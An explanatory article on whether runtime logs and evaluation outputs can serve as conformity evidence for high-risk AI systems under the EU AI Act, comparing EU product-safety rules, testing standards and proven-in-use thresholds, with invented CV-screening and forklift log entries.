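# Can runtime logs serve as conformity evidence for high-risk AI systems?

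## What are runtime logs and conformity assessment, and why is it hard to join them?

A runtime log is a record of events that a system writes automatically while it is in use. Engineers keep these logs mostly to find out afterwards what a system did and why it broke. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. Manufacturers in the European Union go through it before they may sell a lift, a toy or a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to keep logs and that someone assess their conformity before they go on sale. It is harder to determine whether the logs can count as evidence in that assessment.

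The provider of an AI system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. When an employer uses software that sorts job applications, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### Runtime logs, test logs and tool outputs

Suppose an employer uses such software to screen CVs for a warehouse job. Each time the system scores a CV, it might write an entry like this invented one:

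```
time              2028-03-14 09:42:07 UTC
system_version    4.2.1
deployer          Example Logistics
vacancy           shift-lead-0117
input             cv_88213.pdf
score             0.41
cutoff            0.55
result            not shortlisted
human_review      none
error             none
```

Logs today typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. A reader of this entry can tell that version 4.2.1 gave one CV a score of 0.41 on a Tuesday morning, that the cut-off was 0.55, and that the system recorded no human check before it left the applicant off the shortlist. The entry does not show whether 0.41 was a fair score.

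A test log can look identical to a runtime log. Before selling version 4.2.1, the provider may run 10,000 old applications through it and keep the scores in the same format. This is a test log because the provider produced it while testing or validating the system, usually before sale. The provider picks the applications for a test and normally has something to compare each score with, such as an experienced recruiter's verdict. Once the system is in use, the applications come from whoever happens to apply, and usually nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

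Tool outputs are results from software that people use to build, test or monitor a product, such as an evaluation score or a scan report. If the provider uses a statistics package to analyse its 10,000 test scores and finds that women reached the shortlist 0.93 times as often as men, that ratio is a tool output. The same ratio calculated from a month of runtime log entries is also a tool output. In both cases, the ratio can be no more reliable than the records it is based on, and the tool may add errors.

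### How the EU checks products

The New Legislative Framework is the EU's common model for rules on products such as machinery, toys, gas appliances, radio equipment and drones. According to the European Commission, it consists of a 2008 regulation on accreditation and market surveillance, a 2019 regulation on market surveillance and compliance, and a 2008 decision that serves as a template for later product laws. The template, *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), gives lawmakers standard definitions, duties for each kind of business, and a choice of assessment procedures. The Commission also publishes a handbook to the framework, the Blue Guide. The handbook is not binding, but ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a notice from the English accountants' institute, calls it key to interpreting the rules.

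Under this model, a toy maker starts with the legal requirements. Lawmakers state these broadly (a toy must not poison a child or catch fire easily) and leave most of the engineering detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards organisations write at the Commission's request to support a law. Following it is voluntary, but a toy maker that follows one cited in the Official Journal of the EU gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take the toy to meet the requirements the standard covers. The toy maker must show for itself that the toy meets any requirements the standard leaves out.

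It makes that case in the technical documentation, the file where a manufacturer explains how its product meets the requirements. This file includes designs, risk analyses and test reports.

Then somebody has to assess the toy against the requirements. Under internal control, the manufacturer does this itself. EU toy law allows this if the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. Otherwise the manufacturer must go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments. Notified bodies are mostly private, and the manufacturer is their client. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised this client relationship. All four authors work at the German Accreditation Body, the public authority that checks the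 competence of such assessors in Germany.

After the assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, by which it takes legal responsibility for the product, and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own, though shoppers often take it for a seal from an official laboratory. Where internal control applies, no one outside the company has to examine the toy.

The outside check comes later, when a public market surveillance authority checks products already on the market. The European Union's 2008 Decision requires manufacturers, or their representatives, to keep the declaration and the technical documentation available to the authorities, and to cooperate when an authority wants a risk removed. Importers have a smaller role. Before selling a foreign toy, they must make sure that its manufacturer has done the assessment and drawn up the technical documentation.

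So the model leans heavily on paper that the manufacturer writes. That was true long before anyone proposed to add logs to it.

### Which AI systems fall under the model, and from when

The AI Act copies this arrangement for high-risk AI systems. Its legal requirements cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers also need a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting their products. After sale, they must keep collecting and reviewing data on how the system performs in use (post-market monitoring).

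The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes by which an AI system can become high-risk. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. In a lift, for example, software that spots a person in the doorway and stops the doors from closing is a safety component, but software that only shortens waiting times is one only if its failure would put people in danger. That condition comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended the Act in July 2026 and tightened the definition of a safety component.

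Jacobs and colleagues see a flaw in this route. If sectoral law does not require third-party assessment for a product, an AI safety component in it is not classed as high-risk, even if the AI makes the product more dangerous. The objection seems right, though sectoral lawmakers can fix this by requiring third-party assessment for products that contain AI, as they have for some machinery, but they have to do so one law at a time.

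The 2026 regulation has since moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which has always included cars and aircraft. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but reach manufacturers of Section B products only through changes to the sector's own laws. The regulation also obliges the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

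A system can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, even if no physical product is involved. The list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk.

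CV screening falls under employment. In the draft examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk, even if the recruiters can overrule it. A tool that only sorts CV information into a searchable database is exempt. The system behind the invented log entry scores candidates and applies a cut-off, so it is fairly clearly high-risk.

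The European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes internal control for every Annex III area except biometrics, so the provider assesses its own system without an outside assessor. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, and products under Section A of Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law.

None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were to start applying in August 2026, with a further year for AI in regulated products. The 2026 regulation moved the dates:

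| Route to high-risk status | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III (listed uses) | CV screening | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (regulated products) | Door-safety software in a lift | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers' two main reasons for the delay were that the standards and the national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, supports the first reason. It records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, but the rest were still in development that month. A provider preparing for December 2027 therefore has very little to follow that could give it a presumption of conformity, and must decide for itself what evidence to put in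 the file.

The Act also makes a large exception for systems already in use. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without any assessment under the Act, as long as the design does not change significantly. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must still comply by 2 August 2030. Under this exception, some CV-screening tools now on sale may run for years and produce logs without undergoing an assessment that the logs could support.

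### Why logs and assessment do not fit easily

The invented entry dates from March 2028. Suppose the provider first put this model on the market that January. The provider had to complete its technical documentation, carry out internal control and sign the declaration before the first employer switched the system on, so the runtime log was empty on the day of signing.

Providers can partly get around this. The Act lets them test a system in real-world conditions before sale, with actual recruiters and applicants if needed. The resulting records may look just like the entry above, but they are test logs from a trial the provider planned. A provider may also have years of runtime logs from an earlier version when it makes a substantial modification, which is a change that was not planned in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a modification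 requires a new assessment, but the old logs describe the system before the change that prompted it. How much they prove about the new version depends on how much of the old one remains.

The second problem is that the provider largely controls the log. It designs the logging function, decides which events to record, and often holds the entries or shares them with the deployer. The people best placed to remove embarrassing entries therefore have a motive to do so.

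An assessor who doubts a test report can ask for the test again, but can't rerun the events recorded in a log. This weakens the argument that logs should be acceptable because the provider also writes the technical documentation and the whole EU model accepts that, though the argument has some force. If the CV and version 4.2.1 are both still in the archive, an outsider could check that the score comes out at 0.41, but not whether a recruiter really looked at the file or whether someone has since deleted forty other entries. Engineers can build a tamper-evident log, which makes later deletion and editing detectable but doesn't help with events that the system never recorded.

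People who ask whether logs can serve as conformity evidence may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers need not agree.

Someone who asks whether logs can serve as conformity evidence may be asking whether the ability to log is itself a requirement. It is. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events. A CV screener that cannot write log entries fails this requirement, however good its scores are. To show that the system can log, the provider needs a working logging function and some sample entries, which it can produce in testing before sale.

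Or they may be asking whether the contents of a log can prove that a system meets the other requirements, such as whether 100,000 entries like the one above would show that the screener is accurate or that human oversight works. The timing and the authorship both make this difficult, as does the fact that the entry contains a score but no correct answer to compare it with.

A provider signs its declaration once, but the applicants, the vacancies and the recruiters' habits keep changing while the system is in use. A log written after sale comes too late to support the original declaration. It might still help to show whether the system in use is the one the provider assessed, and whether it has changed so much that the provider must assess it again.

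## How does product-safety law treat test records and tool outputs?

Test logs and test reports, like runtime logs, usually come from the manufacturer or someone it pays. EU product law still accepts them as evidence, under conditions that engineers and regulators developed long before anyone applied them to AI.

### What the assessor looks at

Annex II of the European Union's 2008 Decision contains eight basic assessment procedures, called modules A to H, that lawmakers choose from. According to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), an assessment has to cover both the design of a product and its production. Some modules cover both stages, while others cover only one and must be combined with another module.

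| Module | Stage | What an outside assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production | Nothing, in the basic version |
| B | Design | Documents, a specimen, or both |
| C | Production, after B | Nothing, in the basic version |
| D | Production, usually after B | The quality system for production |
| E | Production, usually after B | The quality system for final inspection and testing |
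| F | Production, usually after B | Every product, or a statistical sample |
| G | Design and production | The one finished product and its documents |
| H | Design and production | The quality system for everything from design to final testing |

Under Module A (internal control), the manufacturer must keep its technical documentation for ten years. Stricter versions of Modules A and C require a notified body or an accredited in-house unit to supervise tests on each product or check products at random intervals.

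Under module B, the manufacturer can submit results from its own laboratory, but the notified body can run tests itself or commission them. If a law allows module B without a specimen, the notified body assesses only the documents. In modules D, E and H, the notified body mostly audits the people and procedures that produce the records, and it may never see the test report for a particular product. It looks at inspection reports, test data, calibration data and staff qualifications, and it returns for periodic audits and sometimes unannounced visits.

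The AI Act's internal control is closest to module A. The outside assessment for some biometric systems resembles H1, a version of module H in which the notified body also examines the design. Until the provider ships an update, almost all the evidence has to be about design rather than production, because copies of the same software version don't differ as two painted toys might.

A sceptical reader may never check a module A file. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, or roughly 46,000 across the EU. In spring 2025 they looked at toys and small electronics on four major online marketplaces, and laboratory testing found 84% of products dangerous. The authorities chose those goods because they expected problems, so the figure is a poor guide to the average toy. When hardly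 anyone checks the file, it matters a great deal how the manufacturer got the numbers in it.

### From an instrument reading to a signed report

For example, the red paint on a wooden toy may contain lead. The readings below are invented, but the method and the legal limit are real.

The European standard EN 71-3 specifies a test that imitates what happens in a child's stomach. A technician scrapes off 0.1 g of paint, shakes it for an hour in 5 ml of dilute hydrochloric acid at body temperature, lets it stand for another hour, then filters the liquid and measures its lead content with a spectrometer. If the instrument shows 0.36 mg of lead per litre, the 5 ml of liquid contains 0.0018 mg. The paint therefore released 18 mg of lead per kilogram, which is below the EU toy law limit of 23 mg per kilogram.

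The reading of 0.36 means little by itself. Colder acid or a shorter soak would probably have given a lower number, and a manufacturer that could choose its method afterwards could pick one that gave a lower result. The standard prevents this by fixing the method, which also lets a second laboratory compare its result with the first.

The spectrometer also measures lead only indirectly. It registers a signal, which the technician converts into a concentration by comparing it with the signals from solutions of known lead content. The supplier of those solutions must be able to trace their stated lead content to a recognised reference through an unbroken chain of comparisons. If the stated content is off by 20%, every result that depends on it will be wrong too.

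The international standard for laboratory competence, ISO/IEC 17025, covers the parts of the testing process that a reader can't see in the report. A laboratory that follows it must use trained staff, suitable methods and calibrated equipment, and protect its impartiality. Staff must record original observations when they make them. If they later correct one, they must keep both versions and note who made the change and when. A national accreditation body checks all this, and Ashton stresses that accreditation is a public task, not a commercial one.

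The laboratory must also know its measurement uncertainty. Suppose it measures 18 mg/kg with an uncertainty of 6 mg/kg either way, so the true value probably lies between 12 and 24. The toy passes if the laboratory compares 18 directly with the limit of 23, but fails if it first subtracts the uncertainty from the limit, which lowers the maximum to 17. Both methods are legitimate, so a laboratory that states a pass or a fail under ISO/IEC 17025 has to document its decision rule.

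Finally, the report includes the name of the person who authorised it and a statement that the results relate only to the items tested. Because the manufacturer chose which toy to send, it has to put the report in the technical documentation with evidence that the toys in the shops carry the same paint, such as purchase records and production checks. A manager then signs the declaration of conformity, and the manufacturer is responsible for the toy even though the laboratory is responsible for the 18 mg/kg result.

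Module A doesn't require the manufacturer to use an accredited laboratory. Using one helps if authorities later check the toy, because the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation requires them to take "due account" of reports from accredited bodies. The authorities can still buy the toy and test it themselves.

### Why the tools need evidence of their own

The technician probably used software to multiply 0.36 by 50. If a spreadsheet multiplies by 5 instead, the report will give 1.8 mg/kg, and readers will have little reason to question a figure so far below the limit. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires laboratories to validate their data systems before using them and again after changes. The standard lets laboratories treat ordinary commercial software as sufficiently validated when they use it for its intended purpose.

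ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for medical devices, has a similar rule. It requires device makers to validate software used in their quality system before its first use and, as appropriate, after changes. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. Device makers validate their own application of the software. For example, a maker that counts patient complaints in a spreadsheet would check that its formula counts each complaint once, because the vendor can only show that the program adds correctly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has incorporated ISO 13485 into its device rules since February 2026.

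Car makers have a more explicit scheme for deciding how much proof a tool needs. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a company rates each software tool that it uses in development on two scales:

- **Tool impact (TI).** If the company can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one, the tool gets TI1. Otherwise it gets TI2.
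- **Tool error detection (TD).** The rating is TD1 if the company has high confidence that its process would prevent or catch the tool's mistake, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases.

Together these give the tool confidence level (TCL). Despite the name, a higher level means that the tool needs more proof.

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
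| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A program might run 2,000 tests on braking software overnight and print a list of passes and failures. A bug could make it print "pass" for a test that never ran, so its tool impact is TI2. If engineers repeat the safety-related tests with an independent tool, they can probably claim TD1. The program is then at TCL1 and needs no qualification. If they only spot-check the results, TD2 and TCL2 are more realistic. If they rely on the printout alone, the ratings are TD3 and TCL3.

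At TCL2 and TCL3 the company must qualify the tool by citing a documented history of use, evaluating how the supplier developed it, validating it, or showing that the supplier built it to a safety standard. For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 favours the last two methods. The test program is identical at all three levels, and only the checks around it differ. The scheme therefore covers both the tool's reliability and who would notice its mistakes.

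Even if a tool works correctly, someone can later edit the record of its output. The FDA's 1997 rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, addresses this by requiring audit trails. The computer must log the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change may not hide the earlier entry. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. In 2003 the FDA said it would enforce some of the rule's provisions leniently, including those on validation and audit trails, but companies must still meet the record-keeping requirements in its other rules.

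The EU's counterpart for medicines factories, Annex 11 to its guide on good manufacturing practice, is more risk-based. Manufacturers should consider an audit trail for changes and deletions that matter to quality, document the reason for each one, and review the trail regularly. Regular review is sensible because an audit trail helps only if someone reads it. Even a well-kept trail shows only what happened to an entry after someone made it, so it can't show whether a technician typed in a false reading to begin with.

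EU law on electronic identification and trust services adds a general rule that a court may not refuse a document as evidence solely because it is electronic. The rule does not determine how much the document proves.

### Does an AI evaluation score meet these conditions?

These rules come from different industries, and most don't bind the provider of a CV screener, but they set surprisingly similar conditions for accepting a tool output as evidence. The manufacturer must choose a relevant method before seeing the result and show that the tool works for this use, with more proof where nobody would catch a mistake. It must also know the likely error, keep the original data with every change visible, and be able to link what it tested to what it sells. A named person must be responsible for the result.

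Suppose the provider runs version 4.2.1 on its 10,000 old applications, and an evaluation program reports that the system agreed with the recruiters' decisions 91% of the time.

The provider can keep better records of this score than a laboratory can of the paint test, which used up its sample. It can save every CV, every score and the exact software version, so somebody else can rerun the whole test. Getting a responsible person to sign is no harder than in a laboratory, and the AI Act requires dated and signed test reports anyway. Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. A provider that tries twenty sets of applications and reports only the best result breaks that rule, even if all twenty scores are correct.

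With 10,000 applications, a score of 91% has a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points either way, assuming that they are a random sample of the applications that matter. This margin does not cover errors in the recruiters' decisions that the provider uses to score its system. If those recruiters tended to overlook women, a system that agreed with them perfectly would overlook women too. The chemist can compare the paint with a certified solution, but no metrology institute has a certified reference for shortlists. Article 15 of the AI Act reflects this gap by requiring the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods.

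A CV-screening system's score against recruiters' judgments may still count as evidence, because ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to rely on agreed methods or consensus standards where they can't trace a result to physical units. A provider could have two panels of recruiters judge the same CVs independently and publish how often they agree. If the panels agree on only 88%, a system that scores 91% against one of them has reached the limit of what the test can show. Without such a comparison, a 91% score is good evidence that the system imitates those recruiters but rather weak evidence that it is accurate.

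The error rate is harder to measure when another model does the grading. Suppose the screener writes a one-line reason for each rejection, and a second model judges whether the CV supports it. Out of 1,000 reasons, 50 are unsupported. The grader correctly flags 40 of these and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 sound ones, so the measured error rate is 7.8%, while the true rate is 5%.

The provider can correct this if people have graded enough of the same kind of material to show that the grader catches 80% of bad reasons and wrongly flags 4% of good ones:

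(7.8 − 4) ÷ (80 − 4) = 0.05, or 5%

Suppose the grader's supplier then releases an update that catches only 30 of the 50 bad reasons and wrongly flags 19 good ones. The measured error rate is now 4.9%, more than a third lower than before, although the screener hasn't changed. The new figure happens to be close to the true rate, but the updated grader misses twice as many bad reasons as the old one. A provider needs to recalibrate whenever the grading model or its instructions change, as a chemist would after changing an instrument.

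Published evidence shows that graders can err in systematic ways. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But when pairs of similar answers were shown in the reverse order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only about 65% of cases. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a newer grader may do far better, but the provider still needs the error rate of the grader it used, measured on the kind of text that was graded. The provider should also be concerned if the grader and the screener are built on the same underlying model, since they may then miss the same problems.

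By the logic of ISO 26262, the grader would have tool impact TI2 because it could fail to detect an error. If nobody reads the reasons it approves, it would also have tool error detection TD3, and so tool confidence level TCL3. Spot checks offer limited help. In the first run, the grader approved 922 reasons, ten of which were bad. A recruiter who rereads a random 100 of the 922 has about a two-in-three chance of seeing any of the bad ones.

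The draft Annex 22 on AI, which the Commission put out for comment in July 2025, is stricter and would bar large language models from critical uses in medicines manufacturing. That seems too strict for evaluation work, where people can check a sample of the grades and correct the total. A model-graded score checked this way can reasonably go into the technical documentation. Without that check, the score is like a reading from an uncalibrated instrument, even if someone has signed the report.

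### Is the framework about to change?

The Commission has begun to revise the 2008 framework through a package it calls the European Product Act. It told Parliament to expect the proposals in the third quarter of 2026 (European Commission, 2026). According to MAAK Law, a law firm that tracks the programme, the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation on 6 October. The firm's overview lists no proposal yet for the other part, a single act on conformity assessment and market surveillance. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law with centralised enforcement, a market surveillance fee and liability for online marketplaces.

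A smaller reform is further along. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would require manufacturers to draw up the declaration of conformity in electronic form. Negotiators reached a deal on it and a companion directive on 9 June 2026, and the Council of the EU (2026) circulated the regulation's text later that month. Some sectors are also introducing a digital product passport, which Ashton compares to an ID card for objects. It becomes mandatory for electric-vehicle batteries and certain other batteries on 18 February 2027.

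Electronic declarations and passports change how manufacturers deliver information and could make a file easier to find and search, but they don't improve the measurements in it. Scanning a test report, for example, doesn't correct errors caused by bad calibration.

The Commission's 2022 evaluation of the framework, as Ashton summarises it, raised a more basic problem. The current rules concentrate on when a product first goes on the market, but a product may need a new compliance check after someone repairs or recycles it. The evaluation made this point about the circular economy, but it also applies to an AI system that its provider updates every month.

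## Where does product-safety law already accept records from use?

Some product laws already require makers of machinery, cars and medical devices to keep or collect certain records while people use their products. Safety engineers have also long had rules for treating a component's past service as evidence. These records differ in who reads them and in what they may be used to prove.

| Field | Record from use | Main readers | What it may support | What it cannot replace |
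|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Software changes, safety decisions | National authorities, on request | Conformity of a machine already sold | Assessment before sale |
| Functional safety | Operating hours and failures | Safety assessors | Reuse of an unchanged component | Safety work on the new product around it |
| Vehicles | Changes of driving mode, exhaust emissions | Investigators and authorities | Who was in control, whether a car is clean on the road | Official approval of the model |
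| Medical devices | Complaints, incidents, clinical follow-up | Notified bodies and authorities | Renewal of a certificate | Clinical evidence for the first certificate |

### Machinery logs that exist to show conformity

The closest precedent is the European Union's Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027. Two of the safety requirements for machines in its Annex III call for logs.

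One log records interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market, and it must stay enabled for five years after each upload. A neighbouring clause requires the machine to collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not. The machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.

The other log records decisions and applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are meant to work with varying levels of autonomy. Where software performs a safety function in such a machine, the control system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year after collection.

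Under both clauses, the logs exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with Annex III, after a reasoned request from a competent national authority.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a hypothetical forklift with AI-controlled emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the brake never engages. The driver has no record from which to work out what went wrong. If the decision log covers such a forklift, it might contain an entry like this invented one:

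```
time               2028-05-09 14:03:21.4
software_version   2.3.0
object_detected    yes
person_score       0.31
brake_threshold    0.50
brake_command      none
```

An inspector could tell from this entry that the sensors detected something and that the software scored it too low to brake. Camera failure is therefore unlikely, but the inspector could not tell from the entry why the score was low. To decide whether the forklift breaches Annex III, the inspector would also need the manufacturer's risk assessment and test reports, because one missed person does not show how often the system misses people.

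The driver and the safety representative would gain less, because only a national authority can request the data, and the data may be gone if no authority asks within a year. The clause is also a design requirement for the control system and does not specify who must store the data.

The word "exclusively" is more plausibly meant to stop companies from using the log for other purposes, such as monitoring drivers, than to limit what authorities can conclude from it. Read literally, it might let an authority use the log to confirm conformity but not to refute it. That can't be right in practice, since authorities mostly ask for the log when they have doubts. If they have sufficient reason to think a machine is dangerous, they must evaluate it against all the relevant requirements, and they can order a recall if the manufacturer doesn't fix it.

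It is also unclear which machines need the decision log, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A manufacturer that trains its braking model once and then freezes it could argue that the model does not evolve, and that only the software log applies. Official guidance has not settled the point. According to the *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from IBF Solutions, which sells CE-marking software, the Commission's machinery experts endorsed on 5 November 2026 a guidance chapter covering the software log. In October the drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from the guide's editors. IBF Solutions also lists EN 50742, the standard meant to cover protection against corruption, as a final draft.

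Neither log replaces assessment before sale. A notified body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) advise assessing only the embedded system. An assessor can test the logging function, for instance by uploading a new software version and checking that an entry appears. In Germany, the statutory accident insurers' test body has published DGUV's *GS-IFA-M25* (2026), which sets out principles for a partial examination of protection against corruption. The test body awards no test mark for this examination because the principles contain only the legal minimum.

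Type-examination certificates are valid for at most five years, so the notified body may examine the same braking system again. By then there would be plenty of operating data, but the logging clauses give notified bodies no right to request it. Even if the manufacturer volunteered the decision log, it would only have to cover the previous year.

### What machinery's move to Section B changes

Machinery was also due to follow the AI Act's own logging rules until the European Union's 2026 regulation moved it to Section B. The parts of the Act that still apply directly to machinery are mainly the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, a new rule on real-world testing, and the final provisions. The notified bodies' sheets, last updated in May, still allow machinery assessors to check AI systems against the Act's requirements, citing an article that no longer applies to machinery.

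The Commission must set the matching machinery requirements, due to apply by 2 August 2028, through delegated acts. It writes these laws under a power granted by Parliament and the Council, either of which can block them within two months. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping, and four of its other articles, on quality management, log-keeping, post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can gain a presumption of conformity with the machinery requirements for high-risk AI by following standards cited under the AI Act.

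Ståhl and Romani, officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, call this a two-year limbo and object that standards can't create protections missing from the law. They are right about standards, since a presumption of conformity has no effect unless the law sets a requirement to conform to. The limbo is less serious than it sounds, because AI in other regulated products also has to wait until August 2028, and the Machinery Regulation's logging requirements start about eighteen months before that. Workers would lose out if the delegated acts came late or were weaker than the articles they replace.

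Post-market monitoring requires a manufacturer to study operating data continually, but the existing logs are exclusively for answering an authority's request. If the Commission's delegated acts keep the word "exclusively", a manufacturer may have to collect the same data twice or argue that monitoring is a way of demonstrating conformity.

### When past service counts as proof

Safety engineers had to decide how much weight to give operating history as evidence long before lawmakers did. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, the standard for cars, normally require a company to show how it designed and tested a component. Both also allow the company to argue that a component is "proven in use", based on its record in service.

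Suppose a company has sold a valve controller to chemical plants for years and wants to use it in a new safety system. Under IEC 61508, the company can use the controller's service history as evidence only if the controller has a clearly restricted and specified function. The history must come from the same configuration, used in conditions the same as or sufficiently close to those in the new plant. The company may count only periods of operation in which all failures were effectively detected and reported.

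An annex to IEC 61508 gives guidance on how much failure-free operation is enough. The figures depend on the safety integrity level (SIL), which rises with the amount of risk reduction that people expect from the system. For systems that work continuously, they are:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
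| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million |

A thousand controllers running continuously accumulate 8.76 million hours a year. They would need almost three and a half years without a dangerous failure to support SIL 3 at 95% confidence. If the company hears about only one failure in ten, the same period without a reported failure supports SIL 2 at most.

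ISO 26262 counts hours across a fleet of cars and requires 12 million hours without a reportable incident for its lowest safety level, ASIL A. Levels B and C require 120 million, and level D, which covers functions such as braking and steering, requires 1.2 billion. Three million cars, each driven about 400 hours a year, would reach the level D threshold in one year. These thresholds correspond to only 70% confidence. At 95%, level D would require roughly 3 billion hours.

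For this purpose, an incident is a failure reported to the manufacturer that the component caused and that could have violated a safety goal. The manufacturer therefore needs a reporting system that catches such failures, and must also observe each car for longer than an average year's driving time before counting it. This prevents a manufacturer from adding up the first, easy weeks of many new cars.

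The design, including hardware, software and calibration data, must not change in the meantime unless the company shows that the change doesn't affect safety. An AI provider that updates its model every month would need more than 16,000 copies running continuously to collect even the 12 million hours for ASIL A before the next update, unless it could argue that the updates don't affect safety. That is hard to argue for a neural network, because retraining can alter its behaviour in ways nobody intended.

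The first Ariane 5 flight, in June 1996, shows why the rule about similar conditions matters. The rocket reused alignment software that had worked without trouble on Ariane 4. Ariane 4's flight records were accurate, but they came from a different trajectory. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, and a number became too large for the space that the software reserved for it. Both the main and the backup guidance units shut down about 37 seconds into the flight, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

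A proven-in-use argument covers only the component. The company must still analyse the hazards of the new product and test how the component works with everything around it, and an assessor reviews the argument along with the rest of the safety case. This is a sound way to use operating records for products that stay the same for years and whose failures people notice, but a CV screener meets neither condition very well.

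### Recorders in automated cars

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane and let the driver stop watching the road for a while. Each car must carry a data storage system that records when the automated system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision, or suffers a severe failure. Each entry contains the date, the time to within about a second, the reason if there is one, and the relevant software version.

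The log's main purpose is to establish who was driving. If a car hits a barrier at 17:20:14 and the log shows a takeover request at 17:20:02 and no response from the driver, investigators know that the system was still in control and how long the driver had to react. The log contains no video or sensor data, so they can't tell from it why the system issued the request or whether it should have done so sooner. They get the car's speed and braking from a separate event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash.

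The regulation requires that the data survive a crash as severe as those in the official impact tests, remain readable if the car loses power, and be adequately protected against manipulation such as deletion. The manufacturer must provide a standard way to read the data. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

Data from vehicle event recorders plays a small part in type approval, the official permission to sell a model of vehicle. Before granting it, an authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case and has the car tested on tracks and public roads. But EU law lets national authorities use event recorder data for accident research, including research relevant to type approval. A pattern of similar crashes could therefore lead an authority to re-examine a system it had approved.

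### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

Car makers also have to meet emission limits when their cars are in use, and records from the road exposed a fraud that the official tests had missed.

In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken from three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They connected portable analysers in the cars to the exhaust pipes and drove ordinary routes in California. They also drove one car from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, passed when tested on rollers in a California state laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which was 0.07 grams per mile, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed at or below the limit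 on the road, except on a hilly rural route.

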